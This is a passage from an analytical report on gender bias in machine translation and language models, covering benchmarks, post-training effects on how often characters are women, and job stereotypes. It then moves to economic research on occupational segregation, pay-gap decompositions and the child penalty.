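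A biased system can have a small stereotype gap. Saunders and Byrne (2020) point out in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* that a system that makes nearly everyone male will be right about half the time on both stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, so its gap will be close to zero. Systran's Arabic translations came close to this, with a stereotype gap of only 5 points but a score 49 points higher on men than on women. Researchers still use WinoMT, for example in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), but the test's sentences are artificial and a single figure from it can make a bad system look good.

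### More recent systems

Early studies of how translation systems guess gender used one-line sentences and mostly tested one company's product. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) used 9,805 short English texts, including news items, stories and conversations, that mention a worker without revealing the worker's gender. The texts cover all 436 occupations in the international classification. A language model wrote them, and experts in gender studies and sociology checked them. Six systems then translated the texts into French and Greek.

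The researchers measure bias with GRAPE, which stands for "gender ratio probabilities". For a gender $g$,

$$\text{GRAPE}_g = \frac{p_g - p_g^{\text{ref}}}{p_g^{\text{ref}}}$$

where $p_g$ is the share of gendered translations that use that gender and $p_g^{\text{ref}}$ is the share that the chosen reference point would give. Zero means a match, and 1 means twice as often as expected. Google Translate's masculine score in French, against an even split, was 0.92. Since (0.96 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.92, this means that 96 per cent of its gendered translations were masculine. Against the actual French workforce the score was 0.89, so the masculine form appeared nearly twice as often as men do.

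The results for individual occupations match the prediction from the likeliest-form argument. On average, the systems gave one gender to more than 80 per cent of the texts in 374 of the 436 occupations, and in 293 of them every text got the same gender. Changing the story around the worker usually did not change the gender. Only about 30 occupations had a nearly even split.

Most of the lopsided occupations were masculine, including many that people don't regard as men's work. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues grouped jobs by how people perceive them. Converted from GRAPE into percentages, the masculine share of the French translations was roughly as follows:

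| System | Jobs seen as masculine | Jobs seen as neutral | Jobs seen as feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 98% | 98% | 55% |
| M2M100 | 98% | 99% | 71% |
| NLLB, smaller version | 98% | 97% | 54% |
| NLLB, larger version | 90% | 84% | 41% |
| EuroLLM | 98% | 94% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 | 98% | 93% | 39% |

The systems treated neutral jobs almost exactly like masculine ones. Because most occupations were given the same gender in nearly every translation, the figures around half in the last column probably reflect a mixture of feminine and masculine jobs. The systems made nurses and midwives feminine. Most systems made administrative and specialised secretaries masculine in more than 80 per cent of their French translations, although over 90 per cent of people in that job in France in 2023 were women.

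The output again correlated slightly better with stereotypes than with employment figures. But the stereotype ratings came from a 1975 American study, so the comparison is weak evidence of what French or Greek people believe today.

In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) ran a similar test on translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender and no separate words for "he" and "she". They adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences that don't specify the workers' gender, had 15 systems translate them into Spanish and French, and compared the results with July 2025 employment figures for the Basque Country.

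The highest correlation between the genders chosen in translation and women's and men's real shares of each job was 0.49, for GPT-5 translating into Spanish. The correlation was 0.44 for Meta's open NLLB model, 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. Real job shares therefore account for only about a quarter of the variation in GPT-5's output. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between word embeddings and American job shares. The languages and jobs differ, but a gap that large is plausible if the system learns a graded association and then outputs only the most likely form.

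All 15 systems favoured the masculine. The most extreme case was "housekeeper", a job in which 96.5 per cent of Basque workers are women. Its masculine GRAPE score in Spanish was 23.4, which means that about 85 per cent of the translations were masculine (0.035 × 24.4). The score is so high because GRAPE divides by the reference share, and men make up only 3.5 per cent of housekeepers. The feminine score for the same output would be only −0.85. Receptionists, tailors and hairdressers were also translated as men. Only nurses were feminine across several systems.

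When Murillo and colleagues translated from Spanish or English into Basque, the gender of the person in the source made little difference to translation quality. Problems arise mainly when the system has to add a gender that the source doesn't specify.

### Reflection, exaggeration or a masculine default

Translation output is best described as a masculine default with a few stereotyped exceptions. The Basque correlations show that it reflects the labour market a little. It exaggerates men's majority in male-dominated jobs and women's majority in nursing, but it reverses women's majority among secretaries, housekeepers and receptionists. Neither reflecting nor exaggerating the labour market would produce that reversal. The generic masculine can explain it, and Murillo and colleagues likewise attribute it to the higher frequency of masculine forms in training text.

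This result fits poorly with the reflection view, whose defenders expect output to match the gender of the people who do the job. It only partly supports the entrenchment view. If a system made every worker a man, readers might conclude that women are missing from paid work, but they would learn nothing about which jobs suit women. Only the exceptions, such as nurses and midwives, suggest that some jobs are for women.

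Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training made one chatbot's fictional workers female more often, but the chatbots that translated from Basque and English still defaulted to men. Their translations therefore don't support the view that chatbots over-correct for gender stereotypes.

### Automatic quality scores

Developers can't have people read millions of translations, so they use software that scores a translation without comparing it with a human version. They use these scores to select training data, train systems and pick the best of several candidate translations. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 such scorers on pairs of human translations into eight languages. The two in each pair differed only in the gender of the words describing a person.

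When the English left the gender open, most scorers rated the masculine version higher, and most also gave gender-neutral wording lower scores. When the English stated the gender, most scorers more often gave the wrong version the higher score when the person was a woman. One widely used scorer, xCOMET XL, made 1.8 times as many errors with women as with men. The bias isn't inevitable, since another scorer, CometKiwi 23 XXL, made slightly fewer errors with women.

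The differences in score were often tiny, but even a tiny difference can exclude feminine forms, as always choosing the likeliest form can. Suppose the masculine version of each sentence scores 0.801 and the feminine version 0.799. A developer who keeps only translations above 0.800 discards every feminine one, and a system that prints the highest-scoring candidate always prints the masculine. Zaranis and colleagues found that feminine translations did fail quality thresholds more often, and that choosing candidates by score made output better overall but more biased.

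A biased filter also matters for the feedback loop, because it can make training text more masculine than what people wrote. Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) have since built a much larger test, *GAMBIT+*, which covers 33 language pairs and labels each occupation, so researchers can see for which jobs a scorer rates masculine translations higher. *FairQE* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the bias in the scores.

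### The cost of correcting the output

Unlike these tests, Savoldi and colleagues' *What the Harm?* involves people who need a translation. Its 88 participants, most of them professional translators, corrected Google Translate's Italian, Spanish or German versions of English sentences about people. Two participants corrected each output sentence, one making sure it described a woman and the other a man, so any consistent difference in effort came from gender.

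Correcting 250 sentences took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes for the feminine and 1 hour 8 minutes for the masculine. The feminine versions needed about three times as much editing. Most masculine versions needed none, because the output was already masculine. The feminine corrections took 19 seconds longer per sentence, or about three minutes longer for a ten-sentence biography.

Italian professionals took 178 per cent longer to edit translations into the feminine than into the masculine when the sentences left the gender open, mostly in job titles. When the sentences stated the gender, the feminine took 36 per cent longer, so Google Translate was still getting some women's gender wrong in 2024, though it did better when the English included a clue. Italian high-school students took 330 per cent longer over the feminine, mainly because they changed only the gendered words.

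Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what translators would charge for the work. For about 5,600 words of Italian, a translator who charges by the amount of editing would ask €202.63 for the feminine version and €177.30 for the masculine, a difference of 14 per cent. A translator who charges by the word would ask €177.30 for both and would not be paid for the extra work. The 14 per cent figure is less robust than the finding of extra time, because it depends on the feminine texts just crossing into a more expensive price band.

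The study measured a harm to users, but under conditions that make the harm look large. Every sentence contained a gendered reference to a person, which is common in CVs and biographies but not in instruction manuals. Participants also had instructions to check the gender, whereas a user like the electrician applying for a job in France might miss the errors and spend no time on them.

Savoldi and colleagues found that the gap in effort between the masculine and feminine versions of a sentence was only weakly correlated with the usual automatic measure of bias, the gap in their BLEU scores. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation. The correlation was −0.18 for time and −0.19 for editing, so a developer could narrow the BLEU gap without saving women much time.

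## How language models link jobs with women and men

Translation systems present most workers as men. Chatbots that write stories in English now tend to make most of their characters women, often including the lawyers. But they still make nurses women far more often than they make carpenters women, so researchers have to measure the overall share of women separately from the differences between jobs. The earliest method for measuring gender associations in software could measure only the differences between jobs.

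### Word embeddings

That method used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Each list typically has 300 numbers, according to Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*. A program calculates each word's list from the words around it in a large body of text, so "nurse" and "midwife" get similar lists.

Researchers treat each list as an arrow and measure how alike two words are by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A job's gender association is its average similarity to female words minus its average similarity to male words:

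$$s(w)=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\cos(w,f)-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\cos(w,m)$$

Here $w$ is the job, $F$ is a set of words such as "she" and "woman", and $M$ is a set such as "he" and "man". In an invented embedding with only two numbers per word, "she" is (1, 0), "he" is (0, 1), "nurse" is (4, 3) and "engineer" is (3, 4). The cosine between "nurse" and "she" is 0.8, and between "nurse" and "he" it is 0.6, so the association for "nurse" is +0.2. For "engineer" it is −0.2.

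The subtraction matters because a job can be close to both female and male words. Across 62 British jobs, *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* found a correlation of 0.70 between a job's closeness to female words and its closeness to male words.

Subtracting one word's numbers from another's also gives a direction. The direction from "England" to "London" is roughly parallel to the one from "France" to "Paris", and the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* comes from the same kind of arithmetic. That study used an embedding trained on Google News articles, and the researchers proposed a way to remove gender from it, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019).

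Caliskan and colleagues turned these associations into a statistical test. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words at speed and tend to be faster when a pairing fits their associations. The Word Embedding Association Test uses cosine similarity in place of speed and compares two sets of words, $X$ and $Y$:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean of } s \text{ in } X-\text{mean of } s \text{ in } Y}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ in both sets together}}$$

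Suppose that $X$ contains "nurse" (+0.2) and "librarian" (+0.1), and $Y$ contains "carpenter" (−0.1) and "engineer" (−0.2). The averages differ by 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.158, so $d$ is 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. If all four associations were half as large, $d$ would still be 1.9, because the difference and the standard deviation would both halve. A high score therefore shows that the two sets barely overlap, but the associations could still be weak. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also warns that the test systematically overestimates bias, citing a proof from 2019.

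The correlation of 0.90 between occupations' gender associations and the share of women working in them in the United States was calculated from individual occupations rather than sets. In Popular Science's *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*, Caliskan said the correlation had surprised her.

That correlation is of little help in judging exaggeration. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the same paper, points out that distances in an embedding have no intuitive interpretation. An association of −0.2, for example, cannot be read as "15 per cent women".

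*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* compared the gender associations of occupations in word embeddings with women's share of those jobs in the census. Nikhil Garg and colleagues used a separate embedding for each decade of the twentieth century from 1910 on. The relationship was much the same in every decade, with an association of −0.05 on their scale corresponding to a workforce about 12 per cent female. Jobs split evenly between women and men had almost no association with either. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average association moved towards neutral as women entered more of the occupations.

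Garg and colleagues then tested whether embeddings more closely match the workforce or people's beliefs about it. They used ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job seemed to American crowdworkers, who may not represent the public. The gender associations in the Google News embedding had a correlation of about 0.81 with the ratings and 0.64 with women's share of the jobs. When the researchers used both measures together to predict the associations, only the ratings still had a statistically significant effect. The translation systems' output in the Hungarian study also matched people's perceptions more closely than census data.

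Embeddings are still useful for studying text. For instance, *The Resume Paradox* (2023) used one to measure how gendered the words in women's and men's résumés are. But this kind of embedding gives "nurse" the same numbers in every sentence, and scores based on a model's internal numbers may not reliably predict what the model does in a task. Researchers who study language models now mostly examine what the models write.

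### Pronouns

The sentence "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" doesn't make clear who was late. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), Hadas Kotek, Rikker Dockum and David Sun tested language models on ambiguous sentences like this. If a model picks the nurse when the pronoun is "she" and the doctor when it is "he", it must be using gender, since only the pronoun has changed. The models often relied on stereotypes, and Gadhia and colleagues report that the associations were stronger than American labour statistics would justify.

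Comparison with those statistics matters here, because a model with perfectly accurate beliefs would also show a pattern. Suppose that women are 40 per cent of doctors and 90 per cent of nurses, and that both are late equally often. If "she" was late, the chance that it was the nurse is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69 per cent. If "he" was late, the chance that it was the doctor is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86 per cent. A model that always picked the nurse for "she" would be exaggerating, as translation systems do when they print the likeliest form. (The best answer is that the sentence doesn't say.)

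This test supplies the pronoun, so it doesn't measure how often a model would write "she" on its own. To measure pronoun choice, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, gave 22 models openings such as "My friend is a doctor" and counted the pronouns in the continuations. The openings covered 80 jobs, half of them male-dominated and half female-dominated. Claude 4 Sonnet, tested in May 2025, used "she" 72 per cent of the time, "he" 26 per cent and "they" 2 per cent. Llama 4 also used "she" much more often than "he", while Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen 3 and Mistral were fairly balanced. A preference for women is therefore common but not universal in newer models.

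### Stories about workers

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to write the opening of a story and give the main character's full name, telling them only the character's job. They did this 75 times for each of 106 jobs, in a new conversation each time, and inferred the character's gender from the name. A manual check of 3,000 stories found that this method was correct 98.8 per cent of the time. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now several generations old.

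Women typically made up 65 to 80 per cent of a model's characters, and more in some models. They made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 of the jobs, while men did so in only five. On average across jobs, men's share of the characters was 14 to 29 percentage points below their share of the American workforce, depending on the model. The gap was larger when men's share was compared with the results of a 2003 study in which people rated how male the same jobs were.

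The order of the jobs changed much less. Chen and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of job pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. For GPT-4o's stories and the workforce, tau was 0.54, so about 77 per cent of pairs were in the same order. Across the ten models, tau ranged from 0.34 to 0.66.

Every model's ranking matched the 2003 stereotype ratings better than it matched the labour statistics, with tau between 0.46 and 0.74. This agrees with Garg's result, but part of the difference may come from the job lists. The labour statistics combine writers and authors, who are rated separately in the stereotype data, and a coarser list makes a close match harder.

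Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the surplus of women. Their evidence is that GPT-2 XL, which had no post-training, made 82 per cent of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL is also much older than GPT-4o and differs in size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

### How the level can rise while the order stays the same

Suppose that before post-training, a model writes about characters in four jobs, and women make up the same share of the characters in each job as they do of the real workers in that job. Post-training then triples the odds of a female character (the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man) in every job.

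| Job | Women before post-training | Odds before | Odds after | Women after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 5% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 14% |
| Engineer | 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Doctor | 45% | 0.82 | 2.45 | 71% |
| Nurse | 90% | 9 | 27 | 96% |

Women's share rises in every row, and the average goes from 40 to 56 per cent, but the ranking of the jobs stays the same. If the model writes equally often about each job, women become the majority of its fictional workforce, but the jobs remain almost as segregated, with the dissimilarity index falling only from 57 to 56 per cent.

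This could happen if post-training gave the model a general tendency to write about women, whatever the job. In terms of the logarithm of the odds, the change is a single constant $c$ added to every job:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+c$$

Here $p$ is the share of women before post-training, $p'$ is the share afterwards, and $c$ is log 3 in the example. Making the jobs less stereotyped would require adding more for carpenters than for nurses.

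### One model at four stages

The best evidence on post-training comes from OLMo 3, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. Gadhia and colleagues compared four versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model:

1. the raw model
2. the model after training on example answers
3. the model after further training on pairs of better and worse answers
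4. the model after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check

One study used a language model to generate 19,200 stories about workers in 15 jobs, with or without a university education. Half the prompts stated the worker's gender, and the other half left the model to choose it. A second language model then classified the worker's gender in the 9,600 stories where it had not been stated. On the stories with a stated gender, the second model was correct 90.5 per cent of the time.

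Compared with the raw model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the example answers, 2.77 times after the paired answers and 3.14 times after the final stage. Odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share of women in a job from 50 to 76 per cent, or from 10 to 26 per cent.

The increase over the raw model is well established, but a steady rise from stage to stage is less certain, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the last two stages (1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62) overlap almost completely. Most of the change had already happened after training on example answers.

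The job affected the odds of a woman far more than the training stage did. Those odds were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist, so they were more than a thousand times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter. A university education doubled the odds. Outside the most male-dominated jobs, the surplus of women compared with the American workforce grew with each training stage.

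Gadhia and colleagues' equation has the same form as the one above. It uses one multiplier per stage for all jobs, so it assumes that post-training affects every job alike. The evidence that the order of the jobs persisted comes from their individual shares, where carpenters and mechanics stayed at the bottom.

The training data don't explain the increase. In the 2.1 million example answers and their prompts, female words were only 7.7 per cent more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 jobs referred to men. However, the count doesn't cover the later stages of training, and a surplus of women in stories alone might not show up in it because stories are a small part of what an assistant learns to write.

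The raw model already overrepresented women relative to their share of the workforce in nearly all of the 84 jobs that Gadhia and colleagues considered. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the model to fill in missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity", which could encourage less conventional characters. Chen and colleagues' prompt didn't mention gender and still produced mostly women, so that instruction can't explain the whole pattern in post-trained models.

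When the prompt did state the gender, post-training made stories about men considerably more varied in content at every stage. Stories about women became slightly more varied after training on example answers, but those from later versions were not significantly more varied than the raw model's. A model can therefore write about women more often while its stories about them vary less than its stories about men.

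### From training text to output

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied an earlier OLMo model and its training text, a collection called Dolma. For each of 220 jobs, they took 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words that appeared in the same sentence as the job. Only 28 jobs appeared more often with female words, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85 per cent. Women were underrepresented in the text compared with the American workforce.

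They then generated more than three million passages from three versions of the model and kept those with words for only one gender:

| Source | Women's share compared with the training text | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | – | 25 points |
| Raw model | −8.5 points | 35 points |
| After example answers | +10.5 points | 21 points |
| After example answers and preference training | +27.1 points | 25 points |

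The raw model underrepresented women even more than its original training text did, but post-training reversed the imbalance. The example answers used in post-training contained more male words than female ones, 61 to 39 per cent, but they were more balanced than the original text. In the preference data, the answers that the developers' method favoured were also less skewed towards men than those it rejected. Both sets of data could have moved the model towards women, though neither would obviously have taken it past an even split.

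The comparison between text and output is rough because a sentence such as "the doctor gave her the results" counts towards female doctors, even though "her" refers to a patient. The raw model continued statements, such as one beginning "On a typical day", while the post-trained versions answered requests to describe a person, so some of the jump between them may come from the prompts. Gadhia and colleagues also had to vary their prompts, but less.

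Thaler and colleagues' results also show that the order of jobs can change more than the phrase "same stereotypes" suggests. In the final version, post-training had raised women's share by 51 points in architecture and engineering, from roughly 19 to 70 per cent, and by 47 points in computing and mathematics, all professions that men dominate. Women's share rose by only 10 points in construction and 7 in installation and repair, manual trades that stayed mostly male. A single multiplier for every job could not produce such different increases from such similar starting points.

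### Younger women with less experience

A model could give women the right share of every job and still portray them as more junior than men. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. Half the résumés had women's names and half had men's, matched for popularity, ethnicity and implied age.

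The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. The women were younger, and the men older, than the people in résumés that ChatGPT wrote without a name. The gap also appeared when ChatGPT chose the name and gender itself.

The American census shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work, so a model that portrays women as younger clearly misrepresents the workforce. The lower age may explain why the model also gives women less experience. An applicant would normally supply her own dates, so the invented ones would matter mainly if she let the software fill gaps and didn't check them.

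ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's, so older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. Age explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. ChatGPT had also written the résumés, so the test doesn't show how it would score real ones.

Guilbeault and colleagues found the same association between women and youth in nine older language models and in about 1.4 million online images and videos. They also ran an experiment in which some of 459 Americans searched Google for images of occupations and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. People who picked an image of a woman guessed that workers in that occupation were 5.5 years younger than people who picked an image of a man guessed. Participants chose the images themselves, so that gap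 partly reflects what they already believed. But the gap was still 0.84 years wider than among control participants who already thought of the job as mostly female or mostly male. This is evidence that images can affect beliefs, but the participants didn't use a language model or make a real hiring decision.

Reese points out in *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women* (2025) that it is nearly impossible to know exactly how ChatGPT picked up its bias, because AI companies keep their training methods secret. The studies that trace associations through training therefore use OLMo, although far more people use ChatGPT.

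### Which baseline counts

Thaler and colleagues define amplification as the increase in women's share from the training text to the output. By that formula, the raw model reduces bias (−8.5 points) and the final version amplifies it (+27.1 points). In their discussion, however, they say that the raw model amplifies bias because it makes women scarcer, and that post-training mitigates it. The formula counts women regardless of occupation, although adding women makes the output more stereotyped if they are nurses and less so if they are mechanics.

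Other baselines give different results. The final version and the training text are both 25 points from an even split, but mostly in opposite directions. The raw model underrepresents women compared with the American workforce, and the final version overrepresents them. Shan and colleagues use a stricter standard, an even spread across "he", "she" and newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze". No model used the newer pronouns unprompted, so even a model that divided its characters equally between women and men would not meet this standard.

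To tell whether a model exaggerates the differences between jobs, a researcher has to compare the gaps in women's share between jobs with the real gaps. A baseline for the overall level of women's share doesn't show this, and neither does a ranking of the jobs, which can stay the same while the gaps grow or shrink. In the invented example with four jobs, the post-trained model overstates women's share of the workforce by 16 points on average, but its fictional workforce is no more segregated than the real one.

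## How much stereotypes explain of who does which job

Stereotyped software can affect occupational segregation by gender only to the extent that stereotypes themselves do. If stereotypes had nothing to do with why most carpenters are men, a chatbot that stopped portraying carpenters as men would not change the share of men in the trade. Social scientists have argued for decades about how much stereotypes contribute to segregation. Much of the argument concerns pay, because surveys record what people earn far more reliably than why they took their jobs.

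### How a decomposition divides the pay gap

A decomposition splits the pay gap into an explained and an unexplained part, but the split depends on whose rates of pay the economist uses. Take an invented economy with two jobs, where occupation is the only characteristic:

| Job | Share of women | Share of men | Women's hourly pay | Men's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 70% | 30% | €19 | €20 |
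| Manager | 30% | 70% | €25 | €30 |

Women average €20.80 an hour and men €27, a gap of €6.20. If the same share of women as men worked in each of the two jobs, but women still earned women's rates of pay, their average would rise by €2.40, so occupation would account for 39 per cent of the gap. At men's rates of pay, the same change would add €4, or 65 per cent of the gap. The results differ because the gap between women's and men's pay is larger among managers than among clerks. Both calculations are valid, so an economist has to pick one set of rates or report both.

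Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn (2017) divided the American pay gap of 2010 among many characteristics at once. Our World in Data's *Decomposition of the gender wage gap, 2010* gives their results:

| Characteristic | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 32.9% |
| Industry | 17.6% |
| Experience | 14.1% |
| Race | 4.3% |
| Region | 0.3% |
| Union membership | −1.3% |
| Education | −5.9% |
| Unexplained | 38.0% |

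Education has a negative share because it narrowed the gap, as it did in the EU. Occupation and industry together account for just over half of the gap. *Gender Segregation* (Leoncini, Macaluso and Polselli, 2023) found that women's uneven distribution across sectors was also a major factor in differences in pay and contracts in the UK between 2005 and 2020.

These figures can't show why women and men were in different jobs, because a woman who never wanted to be an engineer and a woman whom every engineering firm turned down both add to the share attributed to occupation.

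### Gaps within occupations

Goldin (2014) found in *A Grand Gender Convergence* that most of the American gender pay gap arises between women and men in the same occupation. She compared college graduates who worked full-time all year, using 469 occupations and adjusting for age, further education and hours. Differences within occupations made up 68 or 58 per cent of the gap, depending on the weights used, and differences between occupations made up the remaining 32 or 42 per cent.

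This is close to Blau and Kahn's 33 per cent. The two analyses appear to disagree largely because Blau and Kahn account for industry separately from occupation. A lawyer at an investment bank and a lawyer at a charity have the same occupation, so Goldin counts the difference in their pay as a gap within that occupation, while Blau and Kahn can attribute the difference to industry.

Goldin argues that the pay gaps within occupations arise because some employers pay disproportionately for long hours and for being available at particular times. Suppose a law firm pays €100,000 a year for a 60-hour week and €40,000 for a 30-hour week. The lawyer on shorter hours earns 20 per cent less per hour. If more women than men work the shorter week, women earn less per hour on average, even though the firm offers everyone the same terms. Goldin found this kind of pay mainly in business, finance and law,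 and less in technology, science and health.

Her account fits the growth of the pay gap with age. In the most recent generations she studied, graduate women started out earning around 90 per cent as much as men, after she adjusted for working time. That figure then fell for years, in some cases to below 70 per cent. Women without children earned almost as much as comparable men. A stereotype that only influenced the choice of a first job would not produce this pattern.

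However, even a breakdown into 469 occupations misses some segregation, as the EU's broader groups do. For example, corporate lawyers and civil rights lawyers share a category. If stereotypes steer women towards the lower-paid specialities, the effect appears as a pay gap within the occupation.

### Earnings after the first child

*Children and Gender Inequality* (Kleven, Landais and Søgaard, 2018) follows Danish parents from five years before their first child's birth to ten years after it, using records of about 470,000 births. Mothers' and fathers' earnings moved in parallel before the birth and diverged sharply afterwards. In the long run, women's earnings fell about 20 per cent behind men's because of children, a gap economists call the child penalty. Lower employment, shorter hours and lower hourly pay contributed about equally. Mothers also fell behind fathers in occupational rank,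 became less likely to be managers, and moved towards the public sector and other family-friendly employers.

The earnings gap between Danish women and men fell from about 46 per cent in 1980 to 24 per cent in 2013. The part due to having children rose from 18 to 20 percentage points, so its share of the gap grew from about 40 to 80 per cent.

That 80 per cent can't be compared directly with Blau and Kahn's 33 per cent for occupation, because the two overlap. If a mother leaves a management job for one with regular hours, a decomposition like Blau and Kahn's attributes her lost pay to occupation, while Kleven and colleagues attribute it to having children. They don't control for occupation because changing jobs is one way having children lowers women's pay.

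Their method assumes that women who have children later show what would have happened to the earnings of women who have them earlier. Two newer studies avoid that assumption by using data on women who try fertility treatment (IVF). Success is close to random once researchers allow for age, so women whose first attempt fails make a good comparison group.

*Is There Really a Child Penalty in the Long Run* (Lundborg, Plug and Rasmussen, 2024) tracked 18,547 Danish women for up to 25 years after their first IVF treatment. Mothers' earnings dropped steeply at first, but after ten years they had caught up with the women whose first attempt had failed, and after 15 years they earned slightly more. The women in these couples already earned about 20 per cent less than the men before treatment. Having children is unlikely to explain that earlier gap, unless the women had planned their careers around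 it.

The estimate in Bensnes, Huitfeldt and Leuven (2026), *Reconciling Estimates of the Long-Term Earnings Effect of Fertility*, falls in between. Many women whose first attempt fails have a child later, so the comparison group gradually fills with mothers of younger children. After correcting for this in data on 10,033 Norwegian women, the researchers estimated that children widened the earnings gap between parents by 15 per cent in the long run. The mothers earned 7 per cent less than they would have without children, and their partners 9 per cent more. The standard method put the mothers' loss at 13 per cent. It overstates the loss because women tend to have their first child when their earnings are about to level off anyway.

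The claim that children explain most of the long-run gap is less certain than it was in 2018, though nobody disputes the initial drop. The effect of having children also varies by country. *The Child Penalty Atlas* (Kleven, Landais and Leite-Mariante, 2024), which measured employment rather than earnings in 134 countries, found that after a first child women's employment fell relative to men's by 38 per cent in Latin America and 9 per cent in Africa.

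Stereotypes may still play a part in the drop. In the Danish data, the drop was larger for women whose mothers had worked little compared with their fathers, even after controls for family background. These women may have learned a gender norm at home, but that norm is about who looks after children, and a translation system that writes "he" for engineers has little bearing on it.

### Whether pay falls as women enter a job

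Occupations with more women tend to pay less, even when they require similar education and skill. Sociologists have two main explanations, and both involve discrimination. One is devaluation, in which employers think less of work that women do and therefore pay less for it. The other is queuing, in which the low pay comes first. Men leave badly paid jobs for better ones, and employers who prefer men hire women for the jobs that remain.

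Levanon, England and Allison (2009), in *Occupational Feminization and Pay*, tested the two against each other with American census data from 1950 to 2000. In simplified form, their test of devaluation was

$$\log(\text{pay}_{i,t})=\beta\,F_{i,t-1}+\text{controls}+a_i+d_t$$

where $F_{i,t-1}$ is the share of women in occupation $i$ at the previous census, and $d_t$ covers changes that affect all occupations alike. The term $a_i$ absorbs every permanent feature of the occupation, measured or not, so the model compares nursing with nursing in other decades rather than with engineering. A negative $\beta$ means that pay fell after women's share rose. To test queuing, the researchers reversed the equation and asked whether low pay came before a rise in the share of women. They found substantial evidence for devaluation and very little for queuing. England, Allison and colleagues (2007), in *Why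 are some academic fields tipping toward female*, had likewise found no sign that falling relative salaries kept men out of American doctoral fields.

The term $a_i$ does not control for factors that change over time. Fuchs-Schündeln and Spitz-Oener, in *Gender and Wages*, point out that an occupation might introduce flexible hours, attract more women as a result, and pay less because its workers value the flexibility. Pay would then fall as more women joined, even though no one had devalued their work.

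To rule this out, researchers need an inflow of women that is unrelated to changes in the job itself. Jorgen Harris (2022) used the rise in American women's education and employment between 1960 and 2010 to predict how many women would enter each occupation as a result. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of women cut men's average pay by 8 per cent and women's by 7 per cent. Over ten years the falls were 9 and 14 per cent. German reunification is another test, because East German women worked in different occupations from West German women. *Does the Gender Composition of an Occupation Affect Wages* reports that a larger share of women lowered pay there too.

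These results make a causal effect likely but don't settle what causes it, since an influx of workers can push pay down whatever their gender. The effect may also be harder to see today. *A Second Look at the Process of Occupational Feminization and Pay Reduction* finds that in American data from 1960 to 2015, the link between women's share of an occupation and its pay weakened until it was no longer statistically significant. But once the analysis allowed for education, the link grew stronger over the period. Women had moved into well-paid occupations that require a lot of education, which hid the pay penalty.

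If devaluation is real, stereotypes can lower women's pay without changing who does which job. If so, women who move into a better-paid occupation in large numbers may also gain less than they would at its current pay.

### Why women and men end up in different jobs

The amount of schooling people get explains little of today's occupational segregation by gender in rich countries, since women there now have at least as much of it as men. The choice of subject matters more. A pupil who drops physics at 16 will find it hard to become an engineer. But a degree doesn't determine a career, and the choice of subject itself needs to be explained.

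One explanation is that men and women have different interests. *Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009) pooled results from vocational questionnaires and found that men leaned more towards working with things, and women towards working with people, by 0.93 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average man is more interested in things than about 82 per cent of women are. This large difference matches the jobs that remain most segregated, such as mechanic and nurse. But it can't explain why occupational segregation in America fell so much between 1970 and 1990, unless interests changed too. Also, teenagers and adults who fill in these questionnaires have already had years of exposure to other people's ideas about suitable work.

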